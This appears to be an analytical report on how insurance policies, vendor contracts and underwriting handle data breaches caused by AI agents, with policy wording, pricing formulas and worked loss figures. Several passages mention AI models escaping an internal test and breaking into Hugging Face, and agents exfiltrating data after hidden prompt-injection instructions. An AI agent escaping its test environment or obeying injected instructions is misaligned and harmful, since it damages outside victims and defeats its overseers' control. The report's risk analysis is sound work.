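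PocketOS might do better with a policy that covers system failures. Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* covers business interruption after either a security breach or a system failure. Insurers generally use "system failure" to mean an unplanned outage without an attack. The kendo association's schedule provides up to £500,000 for each.

Beazley's 2021 form defines unauthorised access to include "the use of computer systems in an authorized manner", almost certainly a misprint for "unauthorized". The corrected definition could cover an agent that misuses valid credentials, whereas the printed one would cover any ordinary use of a computer. A court would probably correct the mistake, but US courts tend to interpret genuinely ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it.

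#### A developer's agent enters another company

When a developer's agent breaks into another business, the victim has a simpler insurance claim than the developer. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion by an outsider, which is what cyber policies are designed to cover. An insurer could object that Beazley's definition refers to "unauthorized person(s)" and an AI agent is not a person. That would be a weak reason to refuse the claim, because outsiders had clearly taken data from the company's systems.

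The developer's own policy is less likely to apply. Chubb treats network security as the protection of the insured's systems, while the victim is complaining about damage to systems other than the developer's. The developer could argue that its own security failed when the agent escaped from the test. It could also rely on the part of the trigger that covers the "unintentional wrongful collection of Protected Information".

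Chubb's policy excludes intentional and criminal acts by an insured. Its list of insureds includes organisations and people but not software, so the agent's behaviour should not trigger the exclusion. A developer is difficult to sue under US hacking law when no human intended the break-in, and the same lack of intent would help the developer keep its insurance.

The developer would have more trouble with Beazley's form, which excludes liability for misappropriating other people's confidential information "by, or on behalf of, the insured organization". An insurer could argue that OpenAI's models took Hugging Face's code on OpenAI's behalf, because they took it while working on OpenAI's test. OpenAI could reply that nobody had authorised the models to take anything. A large developer would normally negotiate its own wording, and it would be wise to settle this point before its next test.

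### Other policies that might pay

A company usually has several kinds of insurance, and one breach can involve more than one of them.

| Policy | What it may pay after an agent's breach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' claims that a technology company's product or service failed | A clinic or shop that only uses the agent usually does not have it |
| General liability | Claims for injury, damage to physical property and some invasions of privacy | Many policies already exclude data breaches |
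| Crime | Money stolen by fraud | Stolen data is not money |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims that managers misled investors or failed to supervise | It does not pay for investigators or letters to patients |

Technology errors and omissions insurance is the most useful of these for an agent's vendor. If 40 clinics claim that a booking agent was defective, the vendor's policy may pay for its defence and what it owes them. This insurance may not help a developer whose agent escaped from an internal test, because the developer was not providing a service to the company the agent attacked.

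How claimants word their allegations can affect which policy pays. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, an analysis by the US law firm Fenwick, calls this "classification risk". A clinic's patients might allege poor data security, which is a cyber claim, while its shareholders might allege that directors concealed the risk, which is a directors' and officers' claim. Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately, which can leave a loss that none of them covers.

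Insurers do not always say which policy covers which loss. In September 2026, AXA XL listed an AI-related data breach among four scenarios that could involve different policies. Hinton (2026) noted in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the company did not say which policy would pay in each scenario.

A company with two policies that seem to apply can face a dispute over which pays first. Chubb's form pays only after any other valid insurance has paid. If the other policy has a similar clause, each insurer can tell the company to claim from the other first.

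### What the January 2026 exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, or amendments, about generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

| Endorsement | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
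|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

All three amend general liability insurance, not cyber policies, and are optional for insurers that use ISO's forms.

CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 could still affect some breaches. "Personal and advertising injury" can include publishing material that invades someone's privacy. If a clinic's agent posted medical records online, the clinic might once have asked its general liability insurer to defend it against the patients' claims. Either one would remove that possibility. But ISO introduced data breach exclusions in 2014, and a clinic whose policy contains one already had little such cover.

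The definition of generative AI is broad enough that an agent built on a language model would almost certainly qualify. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. Trout and colleagues object that the definition treats a system that drafts text and waits for a reply the same as an agent that takes actions, though the risks are very different.

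The number of businesses the endorsements affect is harder to determine. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites a count of 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026. But Erin Kenneally, whose company helps insurers assess AI risk, told Hinton that an insurer may file an exclusion without using it. Businesses may not learn whether they have lost cover until they renew their policies.

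### Sublimits of about a tenth

Many warnings to policyholders say that insurers will pay only about a tenth of the policy limit for an AI loss. Infosecurity Magazine describes a $5 million programme that might pay $500,000. Kovrr, which sells software for working out how much insurance a company needs, repeats the figure in *Does Cyber Insurance Cover AI Incidents?* (2026).

The figure seems to come from an April 2026 Financial Times report about draft wording from two insurers, QBE and Beazley. According to Life Insurance International's summary of the report, the sublimits applied only to specified AI losses. QBE's was for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's AI system and leave the company to pay for their use of it. A policy with a $5 million limit would pay about $250,000, a twentieth of the limit rather than a tenth. Beazley's wording concerned regulatory breaches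 linked to AI, and the insurer said no active policy included it yet.

Neither sublimit would apply if a clinic's agent emailed a patient list to a stranger, though Beazley's might if a regulator took action. QBE said its main cyber cover still applied in full when an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident. The insurance broker Assured (2026) argued that a sublimit for LLMjacking adds cover, because most policies had not mentioned LLMjacking before.

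Some policies have broader sublimits. In Insurance Business' *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, London broker Daniel Winn says that some insurers cover AI up to the full policy limit, while one or two cap it at around £250,000. With that cap on a £5 million policy, the clinic could recover only about £250,000 for a loss subject to the cap. A deployer should check whether a sublimit applies only when AI causes the loss or whenever AI plays any part in it.

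### Whether cyber insurers are excluding AI

Reuters interviewed analysts and eight executives and found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions. By contrast, *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) reports that insurers are adding sweeping exclusions to cyber, errors and omissions, and general liability policies at renewal, including some for claims involving "autonomous decision-making systems".

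Both accounts come from people with a commercial interest. Insurers want customers to believe that their policies will pay, and Jeziorski, who works for a broker, advises companies to ask brokers for additional AI cover. His article names no insurer that has added such an exclusion to a cyber policy.

Separating the different kinds of insurance resolves part of the disagreement. Fenwick describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of cover for AI risks. It finds the broadest exclusions in directors' and officers' policies and employment policies, where some insurers exclude claims arising from any use of AI. Infosecurity Magazine draws a similar contrast. These two sources and the ISO endorsements for general liability support Reuters' account of cyber insurance and Jeziorski's account of several other kinds.

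Particular cyber policies may still contain exclusions. Executives told Reuters that some insurers were discussing two. The first is for losses that a single AI model causes at many companies at once. The second is for an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may decide is not a cyber event. This second exclusion could affect deployers even when nobody has attacked them, although a leak of personal data would look more like a cyber event than an agent's bad purchase would.

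Fenwick also warns that insurers can narrow cover by changing definitions instead of adding a clause with "AI" in its title. A clinic could renew its policy without noticing that mishandled information no longer triggers cover, and find out only after its agent leaks data.

Assured said in April that it knew of no case in which an insurer had denied a cyber claim because AI was involved. This is only mildly reassuring, because few agent claims had probably reached insurers by then. Jeziorski also claims that when employees paste confidential data into public AI tools, insurers treat it as gross negligence and refuse to pay. Neither the Chubb nor the Beazley form lists gross negligence as an exclusion, so an insurer using either form would need another reason to refuse.

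An insurer may refuse to pay if the company's insurance application was inaccurate. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich says that insurers may treat a company's statements about how it governs AI as promises and use them to deny a claim. If the clinic wrote on its application that a person reviewed every message its agent sent, and nobody did, its insurer might refuse to pay for a leak that the policy would otherwise cover.

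### Insurance that names AI

Affirmative cover expressly includes named AI losses, which avoids some of these arguments. Insurers sell it as an addition to an ordinary policy or as a separate AI policy.

Coalition (2024) is an example of the first kind. In March 2024, it expanded the definition of a security failure or data breach in its US and Canadian policies to include an "AI security event", in which AI causes a failure of a computer system's security. This would help a company whose agent followed an attacker's hidden instructions. It is less clear whether the change would help if the agent simply sent a file to the wrong person, because the company's security might have worked as intended.

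Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) makes a broader promise. It mentions an agent that accidentally deletes a database and says the company's cover is built to absorb failures by AI as well as by people. But its table of covered events doesn't include such a deletion, and the article carries a general disclaimer. Coalition's marketing is also inconsistent about claims that a chatbot wrongfully shared data. The article places them under ordinary privacy liability cover, while the company's guide to AI risks says they require an additional endorsement, usually with a sublimit. A customer would need to check the policy itself.

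Separate AI policies cover failures that cyber insurance may not cover, such as false answers or a model that performs worse than promised. Reuters names Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL among the companies offering targeted AI cover. Trout and colleagues found limits of up to $50 million, with some policies covering data leaks. They also describe these products as expensive, hard to obtain and often narrow. Insurers usually want evidence of how a company controls its agents before they sell it a policy.

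A cyber policy's wording can exclude one of the main risks the buyer wanted to cover. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying AI model, because one faulty model could lead to linked claims. Under such an exclusion, the clinic would bear most of the loss itself, since the vendor's liability is also capped.

Such an exclusion would also be hard to apply. If a booking agent sends out a patient list, the insurer may blame the model, while the clinic blames its own settings to keep its cover. In a claim against the vendor, though, the clinic would want to blame the model. Trout and colleagues point out that without proper technical logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the settings were at fault.

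### Whether insurance can pay a fine

Insurance can pay some fines, but only where the law allows it. Chubb covers civil fines from regulators over cyber incidents unless they are "not insurable by law". Beazley lets the insured rely on whichever applicable law most favours coverage. Neither clause can cover a fine if every applicable law forbids insuring it.

Many lawyers think English law would prevent a company from insuring a data-protection fine, at least for serious fault. They draw on the principle in *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), where the Court of Appeal refused to let a supermarket company recover a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed, although that case was not about an insurance policy. The rules vary across the EU, but because GDPR fines require at least negligence, no company there can claim that its fine was for a blameless mistake.

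US states also differ. California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution in cases the attorney general brings under the state's unfair competition law. If California's suit against OpenAI relies on that law, OpenAI would have to pay any such penalties itself.

The cost of dealing with a regulator is easier to insure. *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025), a policy from the insurer CFC, pays for responding to an investigation and defending against regulatory action after a cyber event. Lowenstein Sandler warns that many policies limit regulatory cover to privacy events or security breaches. A clinic might therefore be covered if a privacy regulator investigates a leak, but not if another regulator investigates whether the clinic's use of an agent broke a new AI law.

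### When the insurer pursues the vendor

Once the insurer has paid $575,000 towards the clinic's clean-up, it can try to recover the money from the vendor. It takes over the clinic's legal rights, subject to the same limits. If the contract caps the clinic's claim at $60,000, the insurer normally cannot recover more than that, and it still has to prove that the vendor broke a promise.

The clinic and its insurer may then disagree about who receives the $60,000. The clinic's retention and lost bookings add up to $325,000 of uninsured losses. Many US states let the insured recover its full loss before the insurer takes a share, unless the policy says otherwise. Under English law, the insurer generally recovers what it paid before the insured gets back its retention.

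The vendor may pass the $60,000 claim to its own errors and omissions insurer, subject to its retention. Some of the loss would then have moved from the clinic's insurer to the vendor's, but most of it would stay with the clinic's insurer because of the cap.

An insurer has better prospects against a developer that had no relevant contract with the victim, because no liability cap would apply. If the insurer had paid a company like Hugging Face, it could sue the developer for negligence, though it would still have to overcome the doubts about foreseeability and purely financial loss. But insurers routinely sue over commercial losses, and one that had paid several victims of the same developer would have more reason to test the law than any one victim.

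A policyholder can damage its insurer's claim against the vendor by settling too early. Chubb's form requires the policyholder to do nothing that may prejudice the insurer's position. A liability cap that the clinic accepted before the leak is usually acceptable, because it was a condition of getting the agent. But if the clinic releases the vendor from all further claims after the leak in exchange for a credit on its next invoice, the insurer may reduce or refuse payment.

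## How insurers price agent risk and try to reduce it

Before covering the clinic's booking agent, an insurer has to estimate how often the agent will leak data and how much a leak will cost. For most risks, insurers start with past claims. Motor insurers have decades of accident records, and next year's drivers will probably crash about as often as this year's.

Agents change too fast for past claims to be a good guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can finish without help has been doubling about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. A claim from two years ago would involve an agent that did much shorter tasks, probably with less access to data. Insurers often enter a new market by selling small policies and waiting for claims to accumulate, but many of the claims for agents would involve models that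 customers had already replaced.

It is unclear even whether the risk is rising or falling. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimates that incidents involving leading AI models roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350 per cent a year. Incidents per unit of use would therefore have fallen by about 80 per cent over the two years. AIUC acknowledges that the data are noisy, and the worst incidents seem to be getting more expensive. AIUC also helps insurers price AI risk, so it gains commercially if they decide that claims records are not enough.

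### What underwriters can use instead

An underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, usually begins with a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent deals with customers, whether it takes actions or only recommends them, and how closely people supervise it. They would also ask who manages AI risk at the company and whether that person can explain the agent's safeguards.

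Questionnaires are cheap, but they cover only one day in the year, and customers often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Underwriters may also be too trusting. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys put different questions to different groups, so together they are only weak evidence that underwriters are too trusting.

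An audit against a published standard gives the underwriter evidence from someone other than the customer. The international standard ISO 42001 mostly covers how a company manages AI, and doesn't set a score that agents must reach. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, requires agents to pass tests every quarter. Trout and colleagues rate it well for detail, but they call it burdensome and disclose that three of them work for AIUC. Insurers can't set a price from a certificate alone, because the same certified agent is a much bigger risk when it trades shares than when it summarises documents.

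Tests can examine the particular agent that the customer uses:

| Test | What the testers do | What it might show about the clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Set standard tasks | How its model compares with others |
| Performance evaluation | Give it realistic work | How often it emails the wrong person |
| Red teaming | Attack it, for example with instructions hidden in a booking form | The most sensitive records an attacker could get |
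| Chaos testing | Break one part of the system on purpose | Whether the fault spreads to other agents |

Trout and colleagues would turn the results into a price by multiplying the cost of an incident, its probability per unit of use and the amount of use. They would then adjust for the agent's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many claims at once, and add a profit margin. Suppose the clinic's agent sends 10,000 messages a year and one message in 500,000 causes a serious leak. That gives a 2 per cent chance of a leak each year. If the insurer would pay $575,000 for such a leak, its expected loss is $11,500 a year. With no other adjustments and a 20 per cent margin, the premium is $11,500 ÷ 0.8, or $14,375.

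Testers would struggle to establish the one-in-500,000 figure. If they ran 10,000 trial messages and saw no leak, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about one in 3,300. At that rate the clinic would have three leaks a year. Automated tests can run far more messages, but realistic tests cost money. Tests are therefore better at finding common failures and comparing two agents than at measuring the chance of a rare disaster.

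Monitoring could fill some of the gap. Model providers already know how much a customer uses the model and which tools the agent calls, and they may know whether the customer has switched off a safety filter. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get this data from model providers, much as some motor insurers collect data from customers' cars. Insurers could then see when a trial became a full deployment halfway through a policy. However, a clinic's detailed logs could contain patients' information, and sharing them would create another place for a leak, so summary figures would be safer.

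### Pricing one task at a time

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing agent risk task by task. They describe each task by the customer, the type of work and the trace, which is the log of the agent's messages and tool use. They think a single price per product makes little sense because the same command may be harmless on a test system but ruinous in a company's live accounts.

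Their method has three steps:

1. A program sorts the actions in the trace into types, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting.
2. It scores each action, mainly by how hard the action is to undo. Reading scores 0, sending an email 0.8 and permanent deletion 1. This number multiplies a score for other features, such as how much the action could affect.
3. It combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate what the insurer would have to pay.

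The premium (P) then depends on two measures of the loss (L):

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

E[L] is the expected loss, and θ is a margin added to it. CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for those cases. The insurer needs this second charge because it must keep money available for bad years as well as average ones.

In a worked example by Xu and colleagues, an agent repairs some code and then makes a bulk change to a company's live database. Most of its ten actions only read files, and nearly all the risk comes from making the bulk change without a trial run. They put the possible loss at $29,200 and its probability at 22.1 per cent, for an expected loss of $6,453. To set the premium, they add a 5 per cent margin to the expected loss, then add 0.3 times the CVaR₉₅ (the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases), which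 is $18,327, and a $50 fee. The total is $12,324.

The $18,327 figure looks too low. If the agent has a 22 per cent chance of causing a $29,200 loss, each of the worst 5 per cent of cases should cost $29,200, which would raise the premium to about $15,600. Either premium far exceeds the $80 that the researchers assume a coding company spends on a human review, so a sensible customer would pay for the review before buying the insurance.

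The scoring method also works better for deleted data than for leaked data. In Zenity's demonstration against Agentforce, the attack sent data out inside web-address lookups. A program that classed those lookups as reading would score them zero, no matter how many customer records they carried. An insurer would need to adapt the method before using it for data breaches.

#### What the tests found

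Xu and colleagues first simulated 25,000 tasks for four kinds of customer. A single price for everyone differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while prices based on traces differed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per task, and companies doing financial work paid up to $55,000 too little. Low-risk customers would eventually leave, and the insurer would have to charge the rest more, a problem known as adverse selection.

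The simulation favoured the method because the same hidden failure rate generated both the traces and the losses. Real traces are less informative. On 5,000 real coding runs, the risk score rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Better prices did not prevent losses. Using 1,000 real coding traces, the researchers then calculated the effect of reviewing a task whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. This rule would have cut the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent, to about $3,100, while requiring reviews of fewer than one task in five. Intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool would have required more reviews and left that average loss at about $5,000.

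The drop in pricing error and the 72 per cent fall are both based on estimated losses, because no adequate record of settled insurance claims for agents exists yet. The 1,000 traces were real, but the researchers estimated the dollar losses using their own rules and public incidents. They also assumed how much each review would help, and nobody stopped an agent during its work. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are sensible but doesn't confirm the amounts. The more reliable lesson is that an insurer has to change what agents do to have fewer large losses.

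Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, which could include a booking agent. The method would exclude a general assistant that takes on any task, because the insurer would have no comparable history for setting a price.

### When many customers share one model

Insurers normally reduce uncertainty by adding customers. If 10,000 clinics each have a separate 2 per cent chance of a leak, about 200 will claim each year, and the insurer can plan for that. This stops working if a flaw in one model can cause leaks at all of them. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty that remains however many customers the insurer adds:

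Variance of the average claim → q(1 − q)(S − I)²

Here q is the chance of a shared failure in a given year, S is the expected claim per customer if it happens, and I is the expected claim in an ordinary year.

Suppose the clinics' ordinary claims average $11,500 a year, as before, and there is also a 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw causes a $575,000 claim at every clinic. The variance approaches 0.01 × 0.99 × ($575,000 − $11,500)². Its square root, the standard deviation, is about $56,000. This is a measure of how far the average claim per clinic typically strays from what the insurer expects:

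| Clinics insured | Standard deviation with separate leaks only | With a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80,500 | $97,800 |
| 100 | $8,050 | $56,600 |
| 10,000 | $805 | $56,100 |

Going from 100 clinics to 10,000 removes nine-tenths of the remaining uncertainty when leaks are separate, but almost none when the clinics share a flaw. The expected claim is now about $17,100 per clinic, so if the flaw appeared, paying everyone would take more than 33 years of premiums at that price.

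This is why insurers keep coverage limits low and consider excluding failures of the underlying model. They can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or record which model each customer uses and avoid covering too many customers that use the same one. Trout and colleagues note that many firms keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps when a model stops working, but it can't retrieve patient records that an agent has already sent out.

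q is probably the hardest term in the formula to estimate. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread between agents, but developers have usually patched such flaws quickly, so insurers have no large shared loss from which to estimate the chance of another.

### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make a breach more likely through moral hazard, which *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes as the tendency to behave more recklessly when one does not fully bear the risk. This does not require dishonesty, because a precaution that was worth its cost before the clinic bought insurance may not be worth it afterward.

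Suppose a monitoring tool costs $6,000 a year and halves the clinic's 2 per cent chance of a leak. A leak costs $900,000, of which the insurer would pay $575,000.

| | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| What a leak costs the clinic | $900,000 | $325,000 |
| Expected yearly saving from the tool | $9,000 | $3,250 |
| Cost of the tool | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Worth buying? | Yes | No |

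The tool also saves the insurer an expected $5,750 a year. If the insurer takes between $2,750 and $5,750 off the premium, both sides gain and the clinic buys the tool. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security. On a premium of $14,375, the maximum discount is about $3,600, which would be enough here. That discount would not cover a precaution that cost the clinic $20,000 a year.

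A discount works only if the insurer knows that the clinic keeps the tool switched on. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) found that early policies dealt with this by excluding claims caused by a failure to maintain reasonable security. The threat of losing cover is weaker than monitoring because it applies only after a breach. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a US study in which drivers who let insurers monitor them for a possible discount were already safer than other drivers and became 30 per cent safer still.

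Deployers also have reasons to be careful even when they are insured. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that cyber policies cover only 28 per cent of an insured company's losses in the average breach. These gaps in cover hurt a company after a breach, but they limit moral hazard beforehand. They do little for the patients, because the clinic does not count patients' uncompensated losses when it decides how careful to be.

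### Whether cyber insurance has improved security

The closest evidence on whether insurers could make agents safer comes from cyber insurance, which they have sold for decades. People who think insurers can improve security often point to multi-factor authentication, the login check that the ICO criticised Advanced for lacking, because many insurers now require it for cover.

Accounts differ on when this pressure began. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers' worries in the 2010s made such measures standard. Trout and colleagues think insurers acted too late because competition for customers made it hard to insist on precautions. They think an earlier requirement might have reduced the surge in ransomware (attacks in which criminals demand payment) in 2020 and 2021. Insurers raised premiums sharply after the losses from those attacks.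 Trout notes that insurers can also demand precautions more easily when cover is scarce.

A widespread requirement doesn't show that breaches became rarer or cheaper. Insurers often cite their loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, but the ratio also falls if premiums rise faster than claims. An insurer that pays $60 million in claims on $100 million of premiums has a ratio of 60 per cent. If it doubles its prices for the same customers and pays the same claims, the ratio drops to 30 per cent, although those customers are no safer.

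Comparing insurers in the same year is more useful. Trout and colleagues found that the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst 25% of large US cyber insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They attribute this partly to the better insurers' security requirements and advice. But an insurer can also lower its loss ratio by turning away badly protected companies, which doesn't make those companies any safer.

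In a survey of German businesses, insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years, compared with 250 per cent across the economy. This is more encouraging than indirect evidence because the survey measures losses themselves. But companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, so the survey cannot show how much of the difference insurance caused.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. As Trout describes their research, cyber insurers struggle to price an individual company's risk and sometimes reduce claims by hiring lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. After an agent leaks a clinic's data, for example, a lawyer might advise the clinic not to write down what went wrong. This would help the clinic defend a lawsuit but make another leak more likely. A reply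 published by the Institute for Law & AI, and written by someone who works for AIUC, leaves open whether AI insurers will spread good practice or merely shield customers from liability.

The evidence suggests that insurers can get more customers to adopt a simple, easily checked precaution once losses lead them to require it. Restricting an agent's access to data might be such a precaution. It is much harder to check whether an agent will resist a new form of prompt injection.

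### When insurers can act as regulators

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard they create. For that to happen, companies must be taking too little care in the first place, perhaps because they could never pay for all the harm they might cause or because they are racing competitors. The insurer must also have the means and the incentive to correct them. The main conditions fit some agent breaches much better than others:

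| Condition that helps | Clinic's booking agent | Developer's agent that escapes a test |
|---|---|---|
| The victims are outsiders, so customers' choices do little to protect them | Partly, since patients can change clinics | Yes |
| The harm is an accident, not a crime | Yes for a misdirected email, no for prompt injection | Yes, if nobody intended it |
| The policy is large enough to justify close attention | No | Yes, if the developer buys one |
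| Liability is clear and strict | Partly under the GDPR, seldom in the US | Unsettled |
| The insurer is a specialist, or its customers own it | Only a few specialists so far | Proposed |

The clinic's biggest problem is that its policy is small. Insurance staff told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. An insurer that earns $14,375 a year from a clinic can't send an engineer to study its agent. Trout also summarises research that found a similar divide in pollution insurance. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seemed to increase harm, while cover for disasters such as oil spills seemed to reduce it. Automated monitoring could make small customers cheaper to supervise, but insurers would first need data from model providers.

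Crime makes the insurer's job harder, because a criminal may prefer a victim whose insurer can pay a larger ransom. An attacker who uses prompt injection to steal records and then demands money has the same reason to look for insured companies. Competition also makes the job harder, because if an insurer spends heavily on making a clinic's agent safer, a rival can then offer that clinic a cheaper policy.

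A developer's escaped agent fits better. In December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Trout gave the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. But Trout was referring to losses of more than $100 million, and Hugging Face's known costs seem much smaller.

Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not buy it from a "captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, because a captive would have little reason to challenge its owner. Conventional insurers would probably refuse to provide much more than $500 million, so Trout would have the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Because members would pay for one another's disasters, they would have reason to inspect one another's work. Specialist firms like AIUC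 could gain from such a requirement, though AIUC did not fund Trout's article.

The policy would probably not pay for an intrusion as small as the one at Hugging Face. It could still help prevent one, because an insurer with $2 billion at stake would want to know how a developer isolates its tests and what happens after a warning like OpenAI's on 27 June.

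## One breach worked through in figures

The vendor's contract and the insurance policy divide the same loss, so it helps to follow one breach through both. This case is invented. An online retailer uses a support agent that can read its customer database. An attacker sends in a complaint containing hidden instructions, and the agent emails 100,000 customer records to an outside address. The breach costs the retailer $5.0 million, close to the average in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026):

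| Loss | $ million |
|---|---|
| Investigation | 1.6 |
| Lost business | 1.5 |
| Compensation and legal costs | 1.0 |
| Fine | 0.5 |
| Notification | 0.4 |
| Total | 5.0 |

Investigation and lost business make up 62 per cent of this total, about the same as the 63 per cent SecureWorld gives for the average breach.

The retailer pays the agent's vendor $0.3 million a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The retailer's cyber policy has a $5 million limit and a $0.25 million retention. Some assumptions keep the first calculation simple:

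- The law does not let the retailer insure the fine.
- The vendor is liable up to its cap.
- The retailer can claim every kind of loss from the vendor, including the fine.
- Any money from the vendor goes to the retailer before the insurer.

The figures leave out the insurance premium and whatever the customers lose but never recover.

### Who pays

If the insurer covers the breach in full, the calculation has four steps:

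1. Subtract the fine from the total: $5.0 million − $0.5 million = $4.5 million that the retailer can insure.
2. Subtract the retention: $4.5 million − $0.25 million = $4.25 million. This is within the policy limit, so the insurer pays all of it.
3. Subtract the insurer's payment from the total: $5.0 million − $4.25 million = $0.75 million, which is the fine plus the retention.
4. Subtract the vendor's payment: $0.75 million − $0.3 million = $0.45 million left with the retailer.

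Now suppose the policy has a $0.5 million sublimit for any loss involving AI, the same proportion as in Infosecurity Magazine's example of a $5 million programme. The insurer pays $0.5 million instead of $4.25 million, and the retailer bears $5.0 million − $0.5 million − $0.3 million = $4.2 million. This assumes the insurer subtracts the retention from the loss. If it subtracted the retention from the sublimit, it would pay only $0.25 million.

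Assuming a sublimit this broad is pessimistic, because QBE's draft wording on LLMjacking would not apply to this leak. But Life Insurance International reports that brokers and lawyers for policyholders told the Financial Times they feared insurers would later apply such limits to other AI risks.

If the insurer pays nothing, the retailer bears $4.7 million. In the last row of the table, the sublimit applies again, but the retailer has a separate $3 million cap for data breaches, ten times the vendor's annual fees.

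| $ million | Insurer | Vendor | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | 4.25 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| AI sublimit of $0.5 million | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| No cover | 0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| AI sublimit, with a $3 million breach cap | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The AI sublimit changes the result most. Adding it to a policy that would otherwise pay in full costs the retailer $3.75 million, and a tenfold increase in the vendor's cap, from $0.3 million to $3 million, then recovers only $2.7 million of that. When the retailer has a large uninsured loss, another $100,000 from either the insurer or the vendor reduces its share by $100,000.

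A higher cap is worth much less to a retailer with full cover. The vendor would still pay $3 million, but the retailer would need only $0.75 million of that to recover its whole loss. The other $2.25 million would go to the insurer, whose share of the loss would fall to $2 million. A retailer that paid its vendor extra for this cap would mostly be protecting its insurer, and could reasonably ask for a lower premium.

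Even with a $3 million cap, the retailer can recover only what the vendor can pay. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are becoming more common in errors and omissions policies, which a vendor would normally rely on for a claim like this. If the vendor had no cover and could pay only $1 million, the retailer's share in the last row would rise from $1.5 million to $3.5 million.

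### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the retailer's share in each case.

| Retailer's share, $ million | Original assumptions | Vendor pays nothing | Policy excludes lost business | Insurer recovers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.95 | 0.75 |
| AI sublimit of $0.5 million | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| No cover | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
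| AI sublimit, with a $3 million breach cap | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

#### The vendor denies fault

The vendor might say that its agent worked as documented and that the retailer gave it access to too many records. If that defence succeeds, the retailer loses at most $0.3 million under the ordinary cap and $3 million under the breach cap, so proof of fault matters much more under the higher cap.

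It also makes a dispute worth pursuing. Suppose the retailer has an even chance of winning and would spend $150,000 on lawyers it could not recover. A $300,000 claim has an expected value of $150,000, which the legal costs would wipe out. A $3 million claim would be worth $1.35 million on average after the same costs, though the vendor would probably fight it harder.

The litigation over Blackbaud, a fundraising software company hacked in 2020, gives an idea of how long such a claim can take. Blackbaud had promised its customers commercially reasonable security. After the attack, according to the complaints, it sent them a "Toolkit" for doing their own investigations. Insurers for 97 of those customers paid some of the costs and sued Blackbaud to recover the money.

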